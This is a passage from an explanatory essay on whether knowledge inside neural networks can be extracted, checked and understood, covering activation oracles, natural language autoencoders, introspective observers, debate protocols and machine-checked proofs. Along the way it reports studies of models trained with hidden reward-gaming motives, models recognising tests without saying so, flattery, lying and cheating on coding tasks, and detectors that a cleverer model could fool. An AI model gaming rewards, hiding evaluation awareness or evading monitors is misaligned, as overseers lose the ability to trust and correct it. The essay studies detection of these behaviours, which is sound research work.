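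As a more modest starting point, ARC has proposed estimating the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered networks, or retraining the network from different seeds.

Pessimists have a harder task, because someone may later find the idea that explains a network nobody can explain now. Networks for modular addition also looked opaque until someone thought to describe their computation with sine waves. A more convincing argument would be a proof, for example, that explaining some naturally trained network would break a cryptographic assumption. Without a proof, researchers could study networks small enough to run on every possible input. A network with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion input combinations, so they could count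 exactly how often it does something rare. They could then give an explainer the full training record and a thousandth of the computation used for that count, and see whether it gets the same answer. If many different explainers kept failing on ordinarily trained networks, and did worse as the networks grew, optimists would have to explain why larger models should be any different.

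## Do extraction tools report the model's knowledge or their own guesses?

An extraction tool that gives the right answer may not have got it from the model. Suppose someone gives a tool a model's activations and asks whether the model knows that 113327 is prime. The tool could ignore the activations, divide 113327 by each of the 67 primes below its square root, and answer yes. This would take almost no computation, but it wouldn't show how hard the model's knowledge is to extract, because the tool would have worked out the answer itself. The risk is greater with recent extraction tools because most of them are language models, which have broad knowledge of their own and often guess correctly.

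### Two ways to give the right answer

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their main example, a vault holds a diamond, and a network called the predictor learns to forecast what the vault's cameras will show. To forecast well, it has to work out what happens in the vault, including whether a thief takes the diamond. The developers then train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer.

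Two very different reporters could get a perfect score in training. A direct translator states what the predictor has computed about the diamond, while a human simulator states what a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there. Training doesn't favour the direct translator, and if a few of the training cases fooled the people who labelled them, the human simulator gets the better score.

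The reporter that training finds may depend on how much computation each candidate takes. If, for example, direct translation takes 10^6 operations because the predictor has already computed most of the answer, and simulating a person's judgement takes 10^9, a penalty on computation favours the direct translator. But if the predictor simulates the vault atom by atom, the translator might need 10^12 operations to find the diamond among the atoms. Simulating a person's judgement of the footage still takes 10^9, so the same penalty favours the human simulator. A heavier penalty could favour a cruder reporter that answers yes whenever the footage shows something shiny in the right place. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalties of this kind among many other proposals, and found a possible counterexample to each.

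In informed oversight, the computation needed for extraction limits how many of a model's actions an overseer can judge. Here, it can also determine whether training produces a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge.

### Dividing the credit

Probes raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A large probe might work out a fact from information in the activations that the model itself never combined. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

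For example, a large probe might identify parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy and score 92 per cent on the control task, while a linear probe scores 96 and 70 per cent. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is only 5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. The linear probe's result is therefore better evidence that the model already represented parts of speech in an easily read form.

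Usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues defined in 2020, measures how much a particular kind of reader can learn from an activation. A reader that gives the correct answer a probability of p gets a surprise of −log₂ p bits. Let V be a class of readers, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any reader in V can achieve when predicting Y without seeing the activation X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve when it does see X. The usable information is

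I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Suppose X consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and Y is whether they are equal. Without X, any reader can only guess Y, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A linear probe does no better with X, because no weighted sum of the two numbers helps it predict Y. Its usable information is therefore 0. A reader that can multiply the numbers always gets Y right, so for that reader the usable information is 1 bit. Ordinary information theory, which ignores computation, gives 1 bit for both readers.

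The reader that multiplies has done part of the computation itself, and the formula doesn't show whether the model did it too. When the reader is a language model, it is useful to compare its predictions with those it can make from the input text alone. Suppose it answers a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time from the text and 90 per cent with the activations as well, and its stated probabilities match these figures. Its average surprise falls from 0.72 to 0.47 bits, so the activations have added 0.25 bits. If it had stayed at 0.72, the reader would have learned nothing from the activations that it couldn't work out from the text.

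### Activation oracles

An activation decoder is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words or answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders to answer any question a user asks. They start with a copy of the model they want to read and give it a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder they add one of the original model's activations, v, to the copy's own activation, h, which gives

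h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as the copy's own activation. They then train a small set of extra weights on about a million examples. Some examples are questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and most are requests for the words just before or after the activations.

Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for an 8-billion-weight model and 90 hours on one H200 for a 70-billion-weight model. The examples contain about 65 million tokens. For the 10-billion-weight model described earlier, training on that many tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/15,000 of the computation used to train the model.

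Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on knowledge that the input text doesn't contain, using models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a test with secret coded instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. The oracles often guess wrong, and they usually answer even when they have little basis for it.

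### Answers the model didn't know

A decoder can also answer by text inversion, reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering from that text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with two earlier decoding methods. One task was to name things such as a country's currency. The better method averaged 64 per cent with activations from a Llama model, and the same model also scored 64 per cent from the text alone. With a Ministral model, the method averaged 61 per cent, compared with 68 per cent from the text alone.

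They then taught the models facts about invented people, such as each person's favourite food, and gave the decoder the models' activations from text containing the person's name. The table shows the average accuracy across six kinds of fact for the method that did better on the first task.

| Who had learned the facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the model being read | 0% |
| Both the model and the decoder | 24% |
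| Only the decoder | 27% |

(The last two rows come from a version with at most ten possible answers per question, which makes guessing easier. The other method showed the same pattern, averaging 0, 35 and 37 per cent.) The decoder did no worse when the model it was reading held no information about these people. It evidently recovered the name and then answered from its own memory.

Later oracles do better on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the invented-people test, using facts the oracle had never seen. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to 14 per cent for the open models, and reached 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the oracle must have got some of its correct answers from the model's activations.

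The cleanest evidence comes from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), which tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion weights on 20 secret words. Without activations, an oracle gets the same input for all 20 words, so it can't be right more than one time in 20. With activations, the oracles named the word 22 to 43 per cent of the time, and 53 to 65 per cent when they had to choose from the list.

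These results put a lower limit on the usable information in the activations. Before seeing the activations, a reader has log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of uncertainty about the secret word. The most accurate oracle chose correctly 64.6 per cent of the time. If a reader assigns a probability of 0.646 to the oracle's choice and divides the remaining probability equally among the other 19 words, its average surprise is about 2.4 bits. For readers of this kind, the activations therefore contain at least 1.9 bits of usable information about the word.

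An oracle's failure is harder to interpret. On one of the four models, Torrielli and colleagues got 41 per cent accuracy from a layer three-quarters of the way through the model, but only 6 per cent from one in the middle. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put into words. If an oracle reports no sign of deception, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, or the oracle may be unable to report that concept.

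### Making the oracles more reliable

Secret words are a convenient test, but safety researchers usually want to know why a model behaves as it does. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model maths problems, some of which lacked a necessary fact. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning both with and without the fact. The model's internal state should have differed between the two, but the oracle gave the same verdict on both for 53 of the 54 phrases.

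The oracle had one clear success. Pushing a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate barely changed its text. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read the text did not.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced some of the poor results to training questions that encouraged vague answers and text inversion. To get better questions, they had a language model split a passage of the target model's reasoning in two and ask about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, though the activations from that part could plausibly contain the answer. They also supplied activations from five layers at once, doubled the strength of the added activations, and trained on text the target model had written. Together these changes raised their benchmark score from 0.244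 to 0.435, where chance would score 0. A separate score for avoiding invented claims rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent.

Asking repeatedly also helps. On one secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3 per cent of those were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases produced such an answer. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence doesn't help. In experiments by Torrielli and colleagues, one oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

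Even the improved oracles have not clearly outperformed much simpler tools. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. In an early run, a model trained for the same purpose but given the preceding text instead of activations did about as well as the oracle, though Bauer and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence. An oracle is still more flexible than a probe because it doesn't have to be retrained for each question.

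A question can lead an oracle to guess. When asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation much. The decoder in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is therefore given no question and writes out what the activation contains. Researchers at Anthropic had taken a similar approach in May 2026.

### Natural language autoencoders

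A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into words and back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the activation from that description alone. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

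Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. This score doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text, which brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Without this stage, some runs produced garbled text even as the score rose.

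Further training brought the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the steps by the same factor. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps added 0.1, adding another 0.1 would require going to 100,000. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, which can perform at most about 2 × 10^21 operations in that time. Training a model of this size on just a trillion tokens takes about 80 times as many.

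Editing the descriptions gave some evidence that what they describe affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

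Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained this model to exploit supposed biases in the program that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Without access to the training data, agents using the autoencoder found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents using other tools.

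The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the audited model, so it had the same implicit memory of the invented study from which that model had learned about the biases. A hint in the activation might have prompted it to recall the rest. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy's memory came from the model, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the model was using at that moment. There is some evidence that the verbalizer did not rely only on its own memory. Autoencoders trained just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring program, while those trained two-thirds of the way through did not, and the layer should have made little difference if the verbalizer had used memory alone.

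The descriptions also contain invented details. For a prompt containing only part of a rhyme about a carrot, the description included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, removing a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. The rate of false claims about the text did not fall with training, and claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check than claims about the text.

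### The cost of reading

Running a trained decoder also takes computation. If each description is 300 tokens long, describing one layer's activations at every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 3 million tokens. For a model with 10 billion weights, that is about 6 × 10^16 operations, 300 times as many as running the model on the transcript. Covering 40 layers would take 120 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an actual figure of about 500 tokens per activation, which raises the total for one layer to 5 million.

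This computation is still tiny compared with training the model, but it is too much for routine monitoring. A developer who wants to use no more computation on descriptions than on running the model could describe only one activation in 300 at a single layer. Reading 50 tokens per transcript, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in one experiment, takes about 15,000 tokens of description. That is manageable, but the descriptions can miss things. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and the 50 descriptions often showed no sign of that suspicion.

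### A test with known answers

Anthropic used the autoencoder to estimate how often Claude recognises a test without saying so. The autoencoder's descriptions showed signs of this on 26 per cent of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The estimates also fell when researchers made the tests more realistic, but nobody can check them against what Claude recognised.

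Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its final answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The symbol gave them a known answer, so they could test whether extraction tools predicted it from earlier activations. They measured each tool's performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random case with the symbol than to a random case without it, so guessing gets 0.5.

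Just before the model began to reason, the best linear probe predicted the symbol with a median AUC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.717. An activation oracle reached 0.632, but the same network reached 0.580 without its oracle training, so that training contributed little. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders. The symbol is an imperfect label, because the model used it mainly for prompts that looked like exam questions and often omitted it for safety tests. Still, a tool that can't reliably predict the symbol doesn't deserve much confidence when there is no label to check it against.

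### Asking the model itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a November 2026 paper involving researchers at the AI lab Transluce, describes training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself, rather than passing its activations to a separate decoder. The model answers in a new role, called the observer. The observer has the same weights as the assistant that talks to users, and it receives the same conversation. The questions put to the observer and its answers are hidden from the assistant.

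Supervised training used two kinds of question. In the first, the observer had to predict what the assistant would do, and the researchers took the correct answer from five sampled responses. In the second, the researchers gave the assistant a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting behaviour without seeing the instruction. Reinforcement learning then taught the observer to reason about how the assistant would respond to an altered prompt. Throughout, a form of distillation kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

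The researchers tested the observer on whether the assistant had flattered the user, lied under pressure, cheated on a coding task, made false claims about itself or its actions, or let its values influence a numerical estimate. The table gives the average AUC when each method answered without reasoning first.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the same training but no separate role | 0.877 |
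| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Stronger outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked afterwards | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super are larger than Qwen and learned from the same questions and answers about it. If the training data alone explained the observer's success, both models should have done about as well. The researchers conclude that access to the assistant's own weights probably helps.

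How much access helps is less clear. An outside model with no special training scored 0.828 from the transcript alone, so lack of access can't fully explain the much lower scores of the two trained outsiders. The training may have suited them badly. The observer beat the best outsider by only about 0.08, and that advantage disappeared when both models reasoned before answering (0.823 against 0.822). Access is also not enough, since the original assistant had the same weights and scored only 0.776. Some of the tests were also small, and the one for cheating had only 40 cases.

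The observer takes far less computation than a natural language autoencoder. It can answer a short question about a 10,000-token transcript with little more than one further run of the model on that transcript, whereas the autoencoder needs the equivalent of 300 runs to describe a single layer.

Shared weights could help the observer in two ways. It might use the internal states that led to the assistant's answer, or it might work out what it would have said itself in slightly different circumstances, which a copy of the assistant can do better than a different model. To detect flattery, for instance, the observer could compare the assistant's answer with the one it would have given itself if the user had expressed no opinion. That would predict behaviour well, but the observer would have worked out the result itself instead of reporting something the assistant had represented.

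Training doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the correct answers all come from observable behaviour. The diamond example has the same problem, since two reporters can agree on every case that people can check and disagree on the rest. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* leaves the question open and suggests changing the model's internal states directly. If researchers altered what the assistant represented without changing the conversation, an observer that reads internal states should change its answer.

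## Can people check and understand what has been extracted?

Even when an extraction tool correctly describes what a model represents, someone still has to check the description and understand it. Finding, checking and understanding an answer can take very different amounts of work. Factoring a large number, for example, can be infeasible, but checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, and the result needs no explanation. A machine may check a long computer-generated proof within a day while people need years to follow it.

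### Questioning a stronger prover

An input that makes a circuit output 1 is a short certificate that the circuit sometimes does so, but there may be no short certificate that it never does. Many safety claims are of this second kind, for example that no input will make a model give dangerous advice. Around 1990 computer scientists found that an exchange of questions and answers can replace a certificate. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power asks a powerful prover partly random questions, and the verifier almost never accepts a false claim.

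Take the formula that served earlier as an example of a network's logic:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃).

Suppose the prover claims that exactly two of the eight possible assignments satisfy it. Both sides first rewrite the formula as a polynomial that equals 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other:

P = [1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)] × [1 − x₁(1 − x₂)] × [1 − x₂(1 − x₃)].

The claim is now that P adds up to 2 over the eight assignments. The verifier tests it one variable at a time:

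1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up P over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result. An honest prover sends 1 + 2x₁ − 2x₁².
2. The verifier puts in 0 and then 1, gets 1 both times, and confirms that the total is 2.
3. The verifier picks a random number for x₁, say 5, which gives −39. The prover must now show that P adds up to −39 over the settings of x₂ and x₃ when x₁ is 5.
4. They do the same for x₂ and x₃. By then every variable has a number, and the verifier works out P once without help.

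A prover who falsely claimed three satisfying assignments would have to send a wrong polynomial in the first step. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. If the verifier draws at random from a million numbers, the chance that the prover's next claim is true is therefore at most two in a million. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false claim. Over all three variables, the chance that the prover escapes detection is at most six in a million.

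With n variables the conversation takes n rounds, although there are 2^n assignments. A prover can show that a formula is never true in the same way, by claiming a total of 0. Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But the prover still has to add up exponentially many terms, so an interactive proof makes the answer easier to check but not easier to find. The verifier also becomes convinced that the total is 2 without learning which two assignments satisfy the formula, or why there are no others.

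### Debate and its weak point

Most questions about what a model knows aren't stated as polynomials. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for questions that call for human judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a single step that calls a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without reading the program.

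If each round halves the disputed part of an argument, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. This works only if the honest debater can tell which half contains the mistake. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that debaters in experiments came up with arguments in which nobody could locate the mistake. In her example, the debaters disagree about whether a number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test, called Miller–Rabin, to learn that the number is not prime and that some range must therefore contain a factor. But the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which one. Without doing so, the honest debater will probably pick a range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater's claim about that range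 will be true.

Explanations of networks could run into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an opponent can tell that an argument is wrong but can't find the flawed step. A model might generate an explanation that none of its million components stores a hidden trigger, supported by a separate claim about each group of components. An opponent who knew from the model's behaviour that there was a trigger might still not know which claim to dispute.

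In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and a third colleague avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. That gives up the main advantage of debate, since somebody has to produce the full million steps. In their newer protocol, the prover still divides the claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover earns a larger reward for correctly identifying a larger error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

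Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The argument as a whole then certainly fails, and the prover has little to challenge. Any subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate of 90 per cent is off by only 10 points. If the prover divides that subclaim in the same way, the next error is about 1 point.

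Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, do at least as well as any dishonest prover. For an honest prover to win, it must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and its argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, one mistake is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000. The protocol would reject many such proofs even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check and debate the rest.

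The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. The estimator's computation is comparable to the prover's only up to a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and fixed the mistake. In experiments that predate this protocol, there were some signs that debate between language models made a language model judge more accurate. Those experiments provide little evidence about arguments whose flaws neither side can find.

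### Teaching grandmasters

A judge can learn from a debate which answer to accept without learning anything that helps with the next question. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn to use a model's knowledge. They looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, which plays far better than any person.

AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible moves. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few large entries as possible, that satisfied

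v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activation in the chosen line and z⁻ the activation at the same point in a rejected one. The weighted sum may then measure something that AlphaZero was trying to increase, such as the space its pieces control. They used only positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. That made it more likely that the ideas were ones AlphaZero had learned late.

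Most of the resulting vectors were not useful for teaching. Some represented familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct each remaining vector better than patterns from human games, and removed 27.1 per cent of those. Fewer than two in a hundred vectors passed both filters. Fifty passes over a small set of examples improved the early network's performance on these concepts as much as 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play training would have.

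Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each was given three or four concepts and solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
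| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together they improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the study compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The learning also wasn't always successful. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same theme.

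The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to attack a knight, which tempts Black to push a pawn, and only then moves it to that square. The pushed pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so a queen sacrifice later works for White. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn move was clever, and their score on that concept rose from zero to two out of four.

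The conditions were favourable because the players were among the best in the world and the filters had selected concepts that another network could learn from examples. The result shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned beyond ordinary chess theory, but it does not show how much of the rest they could learn. The players learned from positions and moves rather than definitions, which shows that knowledge can become explicit without a written statement.

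### Proofs that a machine has checked

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians received many proofs that computers could check but people could hardly read. About 45 per cent of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, stresses in *Lean* that only a small core of the program has to be trusted and that other programs can check the same proofs independently.

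Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, explains that someone still has to read the statement being proved. In one example, the code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert will notice this in two lines of code. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and the blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those of the most irregular groups. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all.

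Running the check can also take powerful hardware. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory while checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

None of this makes the argument any easier to follow. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years. Moshkovitz's first impression was that the proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, have little doubt that OpenAI correctly solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but they find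 the written proof "mostly incomprehensible".

The written proof may not be the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean proof and found that they don't match. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it can succeed by changing the argument. The theorem is then true, but Lean hasn't verified the explanation that people read. Similarly, an extraction tool can produce a description that leads to the right prediction but contains invented details.

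The most extreme example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's models. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that it consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had full confidence in the proof, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge released no readable paper. He first said it was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the true figure was 60,000. At ten minutes a page, one person would need about five years of full-time work to read it.

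Lean's check is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proofs himself. Avigad and colleagues care about what people can do with a proof, such as generalise it or connect it to another field, and think a formal proof that nobody uses is worth little. They credit AI with some results that mathematicians understood and built on, including one on the density of the Riemann zeta function's zeros. The first version of a proof is a poor measure of how hard its ideas are to understand, because someone sometimes finds a simpler argument later. Cook, for example, published a simpler refutation of the exponential time hypothesis a month after OpenAI's.

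Most claims about AI models are harder to check than these theorems, because nobody can state them exactly. Lean can verify that a small network's output stays within certain limits, but to verify that a model is honest, people would first have to agree on a definition of honesty.

### Does an explanation have to make sense to people?

The Alignment Research Center intends its explanations to be used by an algorithm rather than by people. The algorithm might, for example, estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The center expects neural networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to fully understand, and thinks an explanation could be as incomprehensible as the network itself.

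People would then depend on that algorithm much as mathematicians depend on Lean. They would still have to decide what the number refers to. In ARC's plan, a catastrophe is whatever its detector classifies as one, and ARC acknowledges that a model cleverer than the detector could fool it. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises the alarm would not include the catastrophes the detector misses. ARC hopes to solve this problem separately.

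Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want explanations that people can understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they call the assumption this requires the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that its knowledge falls within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak form applies this only to most of the important behaviour. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which a model uses but nobody can translate into human terms. In that case, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers who study the insides of networks should consider working on something else.

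They offer no arguments that the principle is true, and they leave others to define the class of explanatory complexity. They motivate the principle with an analogy to computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps people with enough time, good notes and good tools can likewise understand any intelligence of the same class. But a person who carries out a program's steps with pencil and paper doesn't necessarily understand what the program is doing, so the analogy needs a further argument. The chess study fits the principle, since four people learned something new from a network, but the study had filtered out concepts that were hard to teach. A clear counterexample would be difficult to find, because people might later understand a concept that nobody understands today if someone explains it better.

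ARC and the optimists could both be right. Someone with unlimited time and patience might understand a 60,000-page proof that is incomprehensible to anyone with limited time. The principle of explanatory optimism puts no limit on the time a person may need, so it could hold even if understanding a model took far more human labour than anyone could provide.

The two positions also lead to different uses of the word "explicit". If ARC succeeds, a model's knowledge will be explicit for an estimator, which can use it to answer questions with little computation, but the knowledge may remain as implicit for people as it was in the weights. If explanatory optimism is true, people can in principle make the important knowledge explicit for themselves, but only by learning it. The bishop manoeuvre was explicit for the grandmaster after an explanation and some practice, but a beginner shown the same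 diagram and moves would still need a good deal of teaching.

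## What transparency rules can reasonably demand

Lawmakers who want AI to be transparent have to decide who should be able to understand what. A rejected loan applicant, an engineer at the bank and a safety regulator ask different questions, and the answers can take very different amounts of computation.

| Duty | Extraction needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for one decision | The answer to a targeted question about one output | Often a few hundred runs of the model, but finding the smallest sufficient reason can be intractable |
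| Disclose known hazards and test results | None | Whatever the tests take |
| Admit outside assessors | Answers to questions the assessors choose | From two runs for a simple direction in the activations to hundreds of runs per transcript for a natural language autoencoder |
| Give a full account of the model | Everything the model has learned | Unknown, but about as much as training if ARC is right |

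Current law mostly requires reasons and disclosure, and has begun to require outside assessors. None of the laws discussed below requires a full account of what a model knows.

### Reasons for one decision

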